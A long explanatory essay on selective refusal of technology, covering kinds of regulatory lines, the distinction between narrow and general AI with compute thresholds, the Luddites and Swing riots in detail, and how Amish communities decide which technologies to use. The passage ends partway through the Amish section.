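# Selective refusal of technology: historical cases, and the line between narrow and general AI

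## What it means to refuse part of a technology

Selective refusal of technology means rejecting a particular machine, use or ability while accepting the rest of the technology it belongs to. A country that bans the sale of leaded petrol but still allows cars has done this, and so has a family that keeps a television but won't have one in the bedrooms. The refusal can be a private habit, a promise among colleagues, a church rule, a statute or a treaty, and the people it binds may not have had a say in it.

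Most people who refuse a technology don't hate machines in general, though they have a reputation for it. The Luddites, who broke particular machines in the early nineteenth century, were skilled English textile workers whose quarrel was over who controlled the new equipment, according to Brookings' *We should all be Luddites* (2025). The American writer Wendell Berry published an essay in 1988 on why he was not going to buy a computer, then had to explain to readers that he did not plan to give up all harmful technology: "I said merely that I want to limit such involvement." Shah, Stroupe and colleagues (2026) quote this reply in *Refusing Educational Technology*, in an argument about schools. They define refusal as blocking a technology's entry to a place where people can reasonably expect it to do more harm than good, and they add that this is no universal "no". The definition used here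 is a little wider, since people can also refuse a use or an ability everywhere at once.

### Refusal and its neighbours

The opposite of selective refusal is rejecting technology as a whole. Ted Kaczynski, who killed three people with home-made bombs in a campaign against industrial society, wanted to renounce all of it. In 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, urged researchers to give up fields that might produce dangerous self-replicating things, including nanotechnology. The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2000) replied in *Promise + Peril* that the real issue was how broadly to give up technology. He would accept only "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as a guideline proposed by the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation. Under that guideline, researchers would build nothing that can copy itself in a natural environment, but would otherwise carry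 on.

Kaczynski's refusal is total, and Kurzweil's is plainly selective. Joy's could be described either way. A nanotechnologist would see it as the end of the field, while an engineer in another field would see it as one exclusion among many permitted technologies. So anyone who calls a refusal selective has to say which technology people are refusing only in part.

Refusal also differs from regulation of how something is done. A restaurant that fails a hygiene inspection can clean its kitchen and reopen, but a filling station cannot legally sell leaded petrol for cars, however carefully it does so. A workable test for most cases is whether there is any way to comply and still do the thing, though this is harder to apply when a licence exists on paper and nobody ever obtains one.

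People also drop products because they are unprofitable. The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, run by the research group AI Impacts, collects cases of the opposite kind, in which somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but passed it up because of harms that would not directly affect them. The first condition is useful here because it requires the refuser to have given something up. The second is too strict, since workers who reject a machine that threatens their own wages are also refusing it.

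Motives are hard to judge from outside. Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, used two sources to collect cases of organisations dropping AI systems. Ethical concerns played a part in 81 of 91 cases from a public database of AI incidents, but in only 3 of 17 cases that practitioners described in a survey. Development problems, such as missing data or poor performance, played a part in 14 of the 17. Some of the gap comes from the sampling. An incident database will contain mostly scandals, the survey sample is small, and in 5 of its 17 cases the organisation kept building although the respondent thought it should have stopped. Still, anyone who heard about dropped systems only from the news would probably think ethical concerns were a much more common motive than they are.

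People also make the reverse mistake of taking a refusal for a failure. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas (2022) points out in *Paths Untaken* that when a state passes up a powerful technology because of its risks, later observers often assume the technology would never have worked. *Interdependent Navigation and Pragmatic Disengagement* (2025), a study of older Korean immigrants, notes that researchers who measure adoption can mistake a deliberate choice to limit or refuse a device for a failure to learn it.

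### Where a rule can draw the line

Once people have decided to refuse something, they need to say what. There are at least five ways to do it.

- A product-based line forbids a kind of object. In a podcast from University of Minnesota Press, the journalist Brian Merchant describes student groups, such as the Luddite Club in New York, whose members give up the smartphone. Merchant has been looking at simpler phones too.
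- A use-based line forbids a purpose or a setting, whatever the device. Cinemas forbid recording the film, and it makes no difference whether the person in row F is holding a phone or a camcorder.
- An ownership-based line lets people use a thing but not have their own. Some apartment buildings forbid tenants to install a washing machine and provide shared ones in the basement.
- An input-based line limits something that the forbidden thing needs. American pharmacies keep certain cold medicines behind the counter and ration them, because the active ingredient, pseudoephedrine, is also a raw material for methamphetamine.
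- A capability-based line forbids a thing because of what it is able to do, whether or not it has done it. American rules cap the output of laser pointers at five milliwatts. A stronger one is illegal to sell as a pointer even if nobody has ever shone it at an eye.

The choice among these kinds of line matters because each fails in different ways. The pharmacy rule inconveniences many people with colds. The cinema rule troubles almost no innocent people, but it does nothing until somebody starts filming. That delay is tolerable for films but would be less so if the harm were immediate and permanent. A capability-based line applies earlier, but it only works if somebody can measure the capability.

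### Drawing a line and sustaining it

It is easy to confuse two questions about a rule against part of a technology. Drawing the line depends on whether people can tell which side a thing is on, while sustaining it depends on whether they keep to it when they would gain by crossing it.

A clearly defined limit on a technology can still be hard to enforce. An inspector with a power meter can classify any laser pointer in a minute, but stronger pointers are more fun, online shops ship them across borders, and sellers lose nothing by mislabeling them. When a library asks visitors not to use noisy gadgets, nobody could say exactly what counts as noisy, but the rule holds because hardly anyone gains by breaking it.

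Kaczynski argued that a society cannot refuse only the bad parts of modern technology. In a passage that Kurzweil quotes, Kaczynski calls it a unified system whose parts all depend on one another. Progress in medicine, he says, needs chemistry, physics, computer science and an economy rich enough to pay for the equipment. Kurzweil agrees that the benefits and dangers are entangled but disagrees about how they balance. Kaczynski's argument has force against giving up a whole supporting science, but much less against giving up one machine or ingredient, since many of these can be removed without disabling anything else. Cars, for example, kept running after lead was removed from gasoline.

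The objection that a refusal cannot be sustained is harder to answer. Ralph Merkle, a nanotechnology researcher, said in an interview excerpted in Foresight Institute's *Merkle to ACM* that relinquishment, "unless it is absolutely 100 percent effective, is not effective at all", because responsible people will obey and leave the field to everybody else. The philosopher Max More, in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, asked how anyone would stop all companies, governments and hidden groups, and thought that adding coercion would only make the idea frightening. Kurzweil shares part of this worry because he expects a ban on a broad area to push the work underground, out of reach of ethics and regulation.

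How much a few defectors matter depends on the harm. Joy, whom Merkle was answering, feared things that copy themselves, where a single defector might be enough to cause the whole disaster. With leaded petrol, if 99 percent of sales stop, roughly 99 percent of the lead stops too, and the remaining sales do little harm and don't show that the refusal failed.

A line can also fail slowly, because keeping to it can get harder every year even if the rule and the thing it forbids stay the same. Thomas Dekeyser, a geographer who has written a history of people refusing machines, says in the same podcast that people who try to give up digital devices repeatedly tell him how difficult it is. He thinks refusal is harder now than it was for the Luddites, who faced a particular set of machines, because so much of working and social life runs through networked devices.

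### Narrow AI, general-purpose AI and beyond

Conventional software is a list of instructions, while a modern AI system learns from data. As the physicist Anthony Aguirre explains in *Keep the Future Human*, most such systems are neural networks, made of billions or trillions of numbers called weights. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the network scores better at some task.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, short for floating-point operations. (FLOPS often means operations per second, which measures a machine's speed.) The largest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. A machine doing a billion billion operations every second would need a little over three years to do that many.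 Developers finish the main stage of training in weeks or months by running tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips together, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Training compute appeals to rule-makers because somebody can count it, or at least estimate it, before anyone knows what the finished model can do. A limit on training compute is an input-based line.

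A narrow AI system is built for one task or a small family of tasks. Bengio and colleagues give ranking web search results, classifying animal species and playing chess as examples. A narrow system can still be very capable, as with chess programs that can beat every human alive. Aguirre explains the distinction in terms of predictability, noting that everyone can foresee that a top chess program will play chess, even though nobody can foresee its moves.

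General-purpose AI, such as the familiar chatbots, can do many kinds of task, including ones it was not specifically trained for. Some people have called chatbots narrow because their makers start by training them to predict text. Aguirre considers this misleading. Predicting text well requires many different abilities, and OpenAI's GPT-4 acquired some that its developers had neither predicted nor intended.

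The line between narrow and general AI is unclear for some systems. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) presents AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, as the archetype of a specialised system. Bengio and colleagues list a later version, AlphaFold 3, as general-purpose because scientists can adapt such models to related jobs like finding where small molecules bind. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) quotes a European Commission test under which a general-purpose model is one that has more than 10²³ FLOP of training compute and can generate language, images or video. A model that outputs molecular structures would not meet that test, however large it was. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) classes self-driving cars as narrow, whereas Bengio and colleagues count several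 robot-control models as general. Each classification is reasonable for its purpose, but a law would have to pick one.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, here means AI that roughly matches a capable human across most cognitive tasks. Aguirre instead reserves the term for systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, at or above the level of top human capability. Tech Policy Press' *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* calls the term contested. It describes a conversation between the columnist Ezra Klein and the former White House adviser Ben Buchanan in which the definition starts as something better than a person at basically anything done behind a computer, then narrows.

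One definition of superintelligence is AI that exceeds humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), instead defines it by danger, as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. On either definition, a rule against superintelligence has to describe something nobody has yet been able to examine.

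### Why the question is live in late 2026

For years, the usual belief was that a model trained on one field's data would beat a general model in that field. *Generalist large language models in a specialized world* describes how large general models began to overturn that belief. More recent results also favour general models. In *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026), a test of scientific reasoning from experimental images and their context, 24 general-purpose models averaged 37.3 percent and 4 science-specialised ones averaged 25.0 percent. *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) has a closer comparison, between a large general science model and a specialised biology model trained on the same underlying data. On a protein fluorescence task, the general model scored 78.14 and the specialist 2.57. The general model was also bigger, and its makers had rewritten the data in more fluent prose, so breadth may not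 fully explain the gap. In *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*, most of the medical models did no better than several general ones, but the models also differed in generation and scale.

Specialist AI models have not disappeared. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* reports that Google's medical model MedGemma beat much larger general models on some image tasks, and that one small version needed about a five-hundredth of the computation used by the most computationally demanding competitor. In *Why Specialist Models Still Matter*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) got better results on three clinical decision tasks by combining general and specialised models than by using either kind alone.

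Refusing general AI would sacrifice fairly little if specialised systems can do the same work, but a good deal of useful science and medicine if they can't. A ban on superintelligence alone could leave today's general models legal, depending on how its drafters define the term and how far below the dangerous level they set the limit. Some legislators now want a ban of that sort, including Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, whose bill is called the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of 2026.

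## English textile workers against particular machines, 1802 to 1812

Ten years before the Luddites, cloth finishers in Wiltshire tried to stop a machine that, they argued, an old statute already prohibited. Woollen cloth was still rough after weaving. The finishers raised its nap, or fuzzy surface, by brushing it with teasels (the prickly heads of a thistle-like plant), and then cut the nap level with heavy hand shears. They were called shearmen in the west of England and croppers in Yorkshire.

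The gig mill raised the nap by turning a roller set with teasels against the cloth. At an early gig mill in Horningsham, Wiltshire, a man and a boy could do in two hours what took thirty men a day, according to *Horningsham Mills (Wiltshire And Somerset Woollen Mills)*. A crowd of 500 shearmen destroyed the mill in August 1767.

### A Tudor ban on the gig mill

A statute of Edward VI (reigned 1547–1553) prohibited gig mills, but people did not always obey it. The economic historian William Cunningham notes in *The Industrial Revolution* that London's clothworkers complained about the machines during Charles I's reign. In the early eighteenth century clothiers, the merchants who organised cloth-making, used gig mills in Wiltshire and Gloucestershire on coarse white cloth for export. By the 1790s Gloucestershire clothiers were using them on fine cloth too, and their workers did not interfere.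 *Textile industries since 1550*, a history of the Wiltshire trade, explains that the better finish took business away from Wiltshire. When trade slumped after the peace with France, a few Wiltshire clothiers put up gig mills of their own.

In April 1802 two clothiers in Warminster introduced gig mills, their shearmen went on strike, and the strike spread to other mills, as Griffin recounts in *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots*. Clothiers received threatening letters. Attackers cut down one clothier's trees and set fire to clothiers' farm property, and the farm workers refused to help put out the fires. John Jones, who owned a new six-floor factory at Staverton, asked for military protection and then installed shearing frames, which mechanised the cutting of the nap as well. A crowd attacked the factory, but armed guards limited the damage to broken windows.

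The shearmen also took legal action. A prosecution over a gig mill near Marlborough had already failed in 1795. Another attempt, to have gig mills and shearing machines declared a nuisance, also failed. Griffin finds this unsurprising, since the Wiltshire grand jury represented property owners, whom the attacks had terrified. The remaining legal option was the Tudor statute, which the shearmen wanted Parliament to enforce.

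The statute may not have applied to the machine in Wiltshire. The machine had the same name as the one Tudor lawmakers had banned, but Cunningham writes that it was "not quite clear" whether the two were identical. The clothiers were openly breaking the law if the machines were the same, but otherwise the shearmen had no law to enforce.

The parliamentary committee that reported in 1806 largely avoided the question. Its members concentrated on whether the gig mill damaged the cloth, and once they were satisfied that it worked as well as hand finishing, or better, they had no wish to revive the prohibition. A ban meant to protect buyers from bad cloth had no purpose if the machine made good cloth. This was awkward for the shearmen, whose real worry was losing their work, because a machine that finished cloth well threatened more jobs than one that finished it badly.

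The shearing frame was a simpler case. It was undoubtedly a new invention, so the old prohibition did not cover it, although it threatened the same workers at least as badly.

Weavers were also campaigning at the time to revive old apprenticeship laws. *The Industrial Revolution* records that the House of Commons set aside the apprenticeship requirement, first provisionally and later permanently. After two parliamentary inquiries, the *Woollen Manufacture Act 1809* received royal assent on 15 June and repealed several woollen statutes. Randall's chapter on the Luddites, *Engines of Mischief* (2006), treats this repeal as the final defeat in the battle over the gig mill.

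For a few years the shearmen had gained more by illegal action than through the law. Many of the offending mills stopped, and all but the most determined Wiltshire clothiers held off from using gig mills and shearing frames for several years. Much of the county sided with the workers, and magistrates were slow to help the clothiers. Some of the smaller clothiers also disliked changes that would favour their wealthier rivals.

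### Wide frames and cut-up stockings

Framework knitters in and around Nottingham were the first to use the name of Ned Ludd, an imaginary leader. They made stockings and lace in their own cottages on a human-powered machine that had changed little since its invention about two hundred years earlier.

A stocking frame makes a whole row of stitches at once, while a hand knitter makes one stitch at a time. The frame has a line of fine hooked needles, one for each stitch. The operator lays a thread across the needles, and thin metal plates push it down between them to form loops. A bar then presses the hooks closed so that the previous row of loops can slide off over them and hang from the new row. To shape a leg, the operator moves the outer loops inwards, which makes the next row narrower. A stocking shaped this way on the frame was called "full-fashioned" or "full-wrought".

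A wide frame produced a broad, flat piece of knitted fabric. Hosiers, the merchants who ran the stocking trade, had long used wide frames to make pantaloons and other goods without objection. Objections began when hosiers used them for stockings. Workers cut stocking shapes out of the flat piece and sewed them up at the back. These "cut-ups" were cheap and took much less skill to make, so a hosier could employ women and apprentices with little training. But knitting unravels easily from a cut edge, and the full-fashioned knitters thought cut-ups were shoddy goods that would ruin the trade's reputation.

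The knitters also complained about rent and pay. Most rented their frames and had to pay the rent whether or not they had work. In the good years, people outside the trade had bought frames as an investment and rented them out, which brought in more knitters. When demand fell, pay fell too, and some hosiers paid in goods instead of money.

The knitters had no reason to oppose the stocking frame itself, since they made their living on it. In December 1811 the *Nottingham Review* wrote that people were breaking frames "not for being upon any new construction" but because of the poor goods made on them. But the *Nottingham Journal* blamed frames of a new construction, and the Duke of Newcastle told the home secretary that a new machine was letting manufacturers employ women in place of men. Each side was partly right, because the wide frame was an old machine but its use for making stockings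 was fairly new. Newcastle was also right that women's employment was part of the dispute, since the knitters were defending men's jobs as well as the quality of stockings.

The machines the workers attacked are the best evidence of what they opposed. Early in 1811, knitters in the village of Arnold entered workshops and removed the jack-wires from frames that were making cut-ups. This disabled the frames, but their owners could put the wires back. According to Griffin, the knitters left the wires in local churches as "hostages" until the hosiers behaved better. The hosiers did not give way. On 11 March, after a demonstration in Nottingham, a crowd in Arnold smashed 50 frames by Randall's account and 60 by Griffin's. Two weeks later a meeting of hosiers recommended the old prices for full-fashioned work, and this seems to have kept the peace over the summer.

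Then trade worsened and more hosiers turned to wide frames. On the night of 10 November, a group attacked the house of a hosier named Hollingworth in Bulwell. Defenders drove them off with gunfire, killing one. The rest regrouped, forced their way in, and smashed all the wide frames and the household furniture, but left the standard frames alone. They could easily have broken everything, especially after a death, so this is strong evidence that they cared which frames they broke.

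By the end of November the breakers were also attacking standard frames if the hosier paid reduced rates, and in some cases if women worked them. A few hosiers agreed to pay more, and the knitters published an address thanking them and listing the firms that had signed. Randall interprets the list as a promise not to break those firms' frames. In a ballad of the time, General Ludd's wrath is "entirely confined to wide frames" and to people who cut the old prices.

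The knitters set out their rules in a declaration of 1 January 1812, which is reprinted as *A Luddite Manifesto in Nottinghamshire, 1812*. Its signature reads "Ned Lud's Office, Sherwood Forest". It threatened to destroy:

- lace frames that made certain inferior kinds of net, such as "single press" or single-yarn work;
- lace frames whose owners did not pay the rates agreed in 1809 and 1810;
- plain silk frames whose work did not match the proper gauge, and frames whose work did not carry a mark of its quality;
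- any frame at all if the owner paid the knitter in something other than coin.

This line depends on how a frame was used. Every item concerns the goods or the pay, and none rules out a type of frame for every use. A hosier could make a forbidden frame acceptable by changing the work or raising the wage.

The knitters also claimed legal authority. Charles II had granted a charter to the Framework Knitters' Company, the trade's official body. According to the declaration, the charter empowered knitters to destroy frames that made goods "in a fraudulent and deceitful manner". An act of 1788 had made frame-breaking a serious crime, so the knitters declared that act void. No court was likely to accept this, but the knitters evidently thought they were enforcing an existing rule.

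Knitters could easily check on one another and on the hosiers, because the frames stood in cottages and small workshops, where neighbours could see what a knitter was making and ask what the hosier paid. George Coldham, Nottingham's town clerk, complained that the frame-breakers chose their victims in the town with "great Judgement and Discretion", and said it was difficult to find anyone in the trade who did not support them.

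The hosiers' agreements were hard to enforce because only some of them signed, and those who paid less could undercut those who paid more. Each agreement broke down and the attacks resumed. In early February 1812 the *Nottingham Journal* reported nearly a hundred broken frames in a week.

### A bill against frame-breakers and a bill against bad stockings

In 1812, Parliament considered punishing the frame-breakers more severely and giving the knitters some of the regulation they wanted.

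The 1788 law, *An Act for the better and more effectual Protection of Stocking Frames*, set the punishment for frame-breaking at seven to fourteen years' transportation (exile to a British territory overseas). On 14 February 1812 the home secretary, Richard Ryder, introduced a bill to replace this punishment with death.

Hansard's *Frame Work Bill*, the record of the Commons debate three days later, shows that the main disagreement was about whether hanging would work. Opponents pointed out that nobody had been convicted under the existing law, because witnesses would not come forward. They argued that witnesses would be even less willing to testify if a neighbour could be hanged rather than transported. Sir Samuel Romilly, a campaigner against the death penalty, added that the wording was aimed at the wrong people. An organised conspiracy was causing the trouble, but under the bill an idle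 apprentice could be hanged for breaking a tool after a quarrel with his master. Supporters replied that the threat would frighten people, and their families, even if the courts seldom used it. One thought that restoring order would easily justify a few executions.

The House of Lords took up the bill on 27 February, according to Hansard. Lord Byron, the poet, opposed it, asking "Is there not blood enough in your penal code?" It became law on 20 March as *The Frame Breaking Act*. Anyone who broke a frame, or broke into a building intending to do so, could now be hanged. People with hired frames in their homes had to tell the owner about any damage within 24 hours and go before a magistrate within 48, or face a fine and prison. The act was due to expire on 1 March 1814. It covered hosiery and lace, so it did not apply to the shearing frames of Yorkshire.

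The bill's opponents were right about the witnesses. Before the bill was introduced, Coldham had reported that his informants would stop helping if their information might get somebody killed. The next Nottinghamshire assizes tried the accused under the 1788 act, because their offences predated the new one, and transported five men. Yet frame-breaking in the region died down in March. Randall thinks the new act, together with extra troops, changed the atmosphere there even though it was useless for prosecutions. The effects of the act and the troops are hard to separate.

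The knitters then turned more of their effort to Parliament. Their leader, Gravenor Henson, publicly criticised machine-breaking, though many officials suspected him of being Ned Ludd. A "United Committee" of knitters lobbied members of Parliament, and in April they collected over 10,000 signatures within days for a petition to prevent "frauds and abuses" in the trade. Henson was hopeful for a while, writing that "We have only Dr Smith's Disciples to contend with", meaning the followers of the economist Adam Smith.

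The bill from this campaign had two parts, going by the Lords debate reprinted in Luddite Bicentenary's *The Framework-knitters Bill is rejected by the House of Lords* (2012). One part would have regulated the bargain between hosiers and their workers, and the Earl of Lauderdale attacked it as a kind of minimum wage. The other would have banned making a cheap article because it was poorly made. Lauderdale did not name the article, but it was probably the cut-up stocking. Nothing in the debate suggests that the bill would have outlawed any kind of frame. In that respect it resembled the declaration from Sherwood Forest, though it relied on inspectors and courts rather than frame-breaking.

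A parliamentary committee examined the knitters' case, and the Commons passed a bill that Randall describes as "emasculated". In April, two men shot and wounded a hosier, William Trentham. The continuing disorder gave the other hosiers an argument against concessions.

The Lords killed the bill in one afternoon, on 24 July 1812, by postponing it for three months. Lauderdale argued that in slack times a minimum wage would lead masters to dismiss workers rather than pay it. He also opposed the ban on poor goods, saying that they were in great demand at home and abroad, and that Parliament might as well forbid worsted and thread stockings in the belief that everybody would then wear silk. The Earl of Liverpool, the prime minister, said that commerce did best when legislators left it alone, and that Britain owed its commercial superiority to machinery. Britain also had laws, though, against exporting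 much of that machinery. Nobody spoke in favour of the bill, and Viscount Sidmouth hoped that nobody would ever bring up such a principle again.

Lauderdale's comparison with silk works if buyers knew what they were getting. Someone who buys worsted stockings knows they are not silk, and would lose a cheap option under a ban. The knitters argued that cut-ups deceived people because they looked like full-fashioned stockings in the shop. If that was true, a compulsory mark would have dealt with the deception and left the cheap stockings on sale, but it would not have addressed the knitters' fear of losing work to less skilled people. Liverpool's remark about machinery was less relevant, since the knitters were asking for better stockings from the machines they already used.

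### Yorkshire croppers and the shearing frame

Two threatening letters written in Ludd's name in the spring of 1812 show how demands in Yorkshire differed from those around Nottingham. In one, the writer told George Rowbottom, a hosier near Nottingham, to give out no work unless it was "full fashion full price and proper size", which meant he could keep his frames if he used them properly. In the other, the writer told a Mr Smith, who finished cloth near Holmfirth in Yorkshire, to pull down "those detestable Shearing Frames" and offered no terms on which he could keep them.

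The croppers had good reason to hate this machine, which mechanically cut the nap, the work they had trained to do. Randall says it would have destroyed their trade completely. Cunningham adds that the woollen trade had no prospect of growing enough to employ the men it no longer needed.

Starting on 22 February, armed groups with blackened faces broke shearing frames in the villages around Huddersfield. At Honley, James Brook had recently bought a frame but had dismantled it for fear of an attack. The Luddites smashed it anyway and left all his other shears undamaged. At Francis Vickermann's workshops in Huddersfield, however, they destroyed thirty pairs of shears, along with cloth and other property. The Yorkshire Luddites were therefore less consistent than those in Nottinghamshire about what they spared. But the attack at Honley is clear evidence that the machine itself was the target,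 because the dismantled frame was not taking anybody's work.

This was still a selective refusal. The croppers wanted to go on finishing cloth with the tools they had, but people in the district did not reject every new machine. Yorkshire workers had resisted the scribbling engine, which prepares wool for spinning, in the 1780s, but then broadly accepted it because it fitted into the small workshops where they already worked. The line they drew against the shearing frame was product-based, and it was easy to apply because the frame was easy to tell apart from hand shears.

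For a few weeks the refusal worked. Many small masters had bought shearing frames reluctantly, because they could not otherwise match the prices of rivals who had them. By early April most of these masters had taken their frames down or lost them to the Luddites. That left the large mills, whose owners had campaigned for the repeal of the old woollen laws and had no intention of giving in.

On 9 April a crowd of about three hundred wrecked the frames in Joseph Foster's mill at Horbury. Three nights later another large party attacked William Cartwright's mill at Rawfolds. Cartwright had barricaded the windows with flagstones and had soldiers sleeping inside. The attackers failed to break down the doors, and two of them died of their wounds. Later that month a group of Luddites murdered another mill owner, William Horsfall.

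The small masters did not put their shearing frames back up, but the fortified mills kept theirs running. While the mills did so, they would take the small masters' trade. In Randall's view, the croppers' dilemma was that they could frighten the weaker firms into giving up the machine, but this mostly helped the stronger firms they could not frighten.

In Lancashire and Cheshire, workers also objected to the machine itself, in this case the power loom. A spy's informants among the weavers agreed that "they are determined to do away with those steam looms". Crowds also rioted over the price of food, and political radicals were active in the same towns. On 24 April rioters burned down a mill at Westhoughton with some 170 steam looms inside. One firm at Middleton announced that it would stop using its looms, but the weavers won no wider concession.

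The government sent troops into the disturbed regions, and one estimate that Randall reports puts their number at perhaps 35,000, including the militia. Machine-breaking had largely stopped by the end of April 1812, although historians generally date the end of the Luddite threat to the mass hangings of January 1813.

### What historians think the Luddites wanted

The best-known explanation of machine-breaking comes from the historian Eric Hobsbawm, who called it "collective bargaining by riot" in a 1952 essay. Workers who could not easily win a strike could put pressure on employers by damaging their property. Griffin cites striking miners near Newcastle who smashed pumping engines in 1789. The pumps kept the mines dry and did not replace anybody, so the miners cannot have been objecting to the technology.

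Hobsbawm's account fits Nottingham well. A hosier's frames were expensive and scattered around the countryside, and knitters had broken them in earlier disputes over apprentices and pay. The account fits Yorkshire much less well. Hobsbawm associated bargaining by machine-breaking with a lack of organised unions, but the shearmen and croppers had some of the strongest craft organisations of their day.

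Historians disagree about how closely the frame-breakers and the petitioners were connected. Malcolm Thomis separated them, and saw machine-breaking as a sign that trade unions were weak or missing. Randall doubts this division, because the communities that readily signed Henson's petition had also protected the breakers with their silence. Matthew Roberts, whose work Griffin discusses, found that unions and the law mattered a good deal in Nottingham but were not central in the surrounding villages. On this evidence, the knitters probably shared grievances but not a single plan.

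E. P. Thompson, in *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963), placed the Luddites at the moment when the state was dropping its old laws protecting workers and imposing a free market, and called Luddism "a quasi-insurrectionary movement". Thomis saw the Luddites as people who broke machines as "a deliberate, calculated policy", not as revolutionaries. Randall treats industrial, radical and revolutionary protest as a mixture that varied by time and place. Thompson's point about the law holds up whichever of them is right about revolution, because by August 1812 Parliament had rejected the shearmen's statute, the knitters' charter and the knitters' later bill.

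The literary scholar Kevin Binfield studied the Luddites' own writings and found that those from the Midlands appealed to principles the government had once approved, while those from Yorkshire were more threatening. Randall's explanation is that the Yorkshire croppers had lost their case in Parliament in 1809 and had nobody left to persuade, whereas the Midlands knitters still hoped for a law. The mild tone in Nottingham may therefore partly reflect better prospects, as well as a different attitude to machines.

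Griffin's survey concludes that workers rarely broke machines simply because they were new. In most cases the machines had been around for some time, and either trade had collapsed or employers had started using them differently. *Rage against the Machines*, by the economists Caprettini and Voth (2020), gives more weight to the machines. It studies a later wave of unrest, the Swing riots of 1830 to 1832, in which farm labourers burned barns and ricks, demanded higher wages and destroyed threshing machines. These machines separated grain from its husks, work that men had done by hand and that had provided up to half of a rural labourer's winter income.

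Caprettini and Voth searched 60 regional newspapers for advertisements that mentioned threshing machines, added machines listed in agricultural surveys, and compared the results with records of riots in 9,674 parishes. The chance of a riot was 13.6 percent in parishes with no recorded machine and 26.1 percent in parishes with at least one.

That comparison alone could mislead, because farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble, and some other feature of a parish may have encouraged both machines and riots. Differences in soil provide another test. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, and British farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay, so parishes with more clay should have had fewer machines for reasons unrelated to the labourers' mood. Those parishes did have fewer machines, and also fewer riots, although before 1830 clay had made no clear difference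 to unrest.

In the fullest version of the analysis, a parish entirely on heavy soil had 0.033 fewer recorded machines and 0.214 fewer riots than a parish with no heavy soil, which implies about 6.5 extra riots per machine. This figure is implausibly large if taken literally, since the average parish had 0.3 riots and a simpler comparison gives only about 0.35 to 0.39 per machine. Undercounting of machines could explain much of the gap. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those parishes had appeared in the advertisements. If the count missed machines at that rate everywhere, the true effect would be nearer 0.7 riots per machine. The method also assumes that soil affected riots only through threshing machines, which nobody can fully prove.

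Even the smaller figure makes it hard to argue that the machines were merely convenient targets. But their effect on rioting depended on what other ways labourers had to make a living. The link between machines and riots was about a third as strong in parishes near manufacturing towns, where people could look for other work. It was stronger where landowners had enclosed the commons on which poor families used to keep animals. Caprettini and Voth regard these last results as suggestive. The results fit Griffin's observation that threshing machines had run for decades in many places before anyone attacked them, and that the crowds of 1830 usually also wanted better wages or poor relief.

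The Swing rioters were more successful than the Luddites had been. In many districts threshing machines did not return to general use until the start of the 1840s, partly because farmers who repaired or replaced theirs risked arson. The courts had 19 people hanged and 505 transported.

The journalist Brian Merchant's book *Blood in the Machine* (2023) presents the Luddites as workers who objected to how factory owners used machines against them, and compares those owners with companies such as Amazon and Uber. This account is much closer to the evidence than the popular idea that the Luddites feared anything new, and it fits the Nottingham knitters almost exactly. It fits the croppers less well, because the shearing frame was meant to replace them, and it is hard to see how any wage could have reconciled them to it.

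## How Amish communities decide which technologies to use

Amish churches make rules only for their own members, whereas the English croppers tried to keep a machine out of other people's mills. The Amish are a Christian group that grew out of the Anabaptist movement of sixteenth-century Europe. They are named after Jakob Ammann, a convert who pressed for reforms in the 1690s. Anabaptists baptise only people old enough to ask for it, so someone born into an Amish family becomes a member by choice, usually as a young adult. Members dress plainly, speak a German dialect among themselves and travel by horse and buggy.

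The Amish also own plenty of machinery. Elizabethtown College's *Technology* lists gas grills, shop tools and some farm equipment among the things they readily buy. In *You hold the whole world in your hand*, Nolt describes an Amish man who holds patents and runs a workshop full of modern machine tools but rejects cell phones.

### The Ordnung and how it changes

Each church district, a congregation of a few dozen households at most, has its own Ordnung (German for "order"), a usually unwritten set of rules about clothing, technology and behaviour. According to Elizabethtown College's *Regulations*, the traditionalist Old Order Amish forbid taking electricity from public lines and owning cars, televisions, radios or personal computers. Members promise to obey the Ordnung when they are baptised. Umble (2003), in *Sinful Network or Divine Service*, connects the Ordnung with *Gelassenheit*,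 the ideal of yielding to God, the church, one's elders and tradition. Nolt says the main danger the churches see in technology is that it makes people independent of one another.

Amish people often start using a new device before there is any rule about it. Jameson Wetmore, who studies technology and society at Arizona State University, gave UnHerd the example of a man who gets fed up with axes and starts using a chainsaw. His neighbours may give him stern looks, but he has broken no rule. The district discusses whether it wants chainsaws at its next six-monthly meeting.

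That meeting is for members only and takes place two weeks before communion. According to Amish America's *What is the Amish Ordnung?*, the congregation has to agree on the Ordnung before communion, so an unresolved quarrel can delay the service. Baptised men and women have equal votes, though only men become leaders. A bishop can't decide for the church, but he manages the agenda and can put off a decision or overlook a gradual change. Leaders may also allow a technology temporarily, or wait to see how it affects another district.

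Amish communities decide only partly through formal discussion. An Old Order man from Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, whose talk appears in Amish America's *2013 Amish Conference*, said that no council meets regularly to list what to allow. He said change "slides in incrementally", often by default, and usually starts with individuals who need to make a living. In Nolt's account, formal discussion mostly reaffirms old customs, which leaves members room to experiment with whatever the customs don't cover. For instance, a district might confirm that nobody may have a telephone in the house, but not say how far away it has to be.

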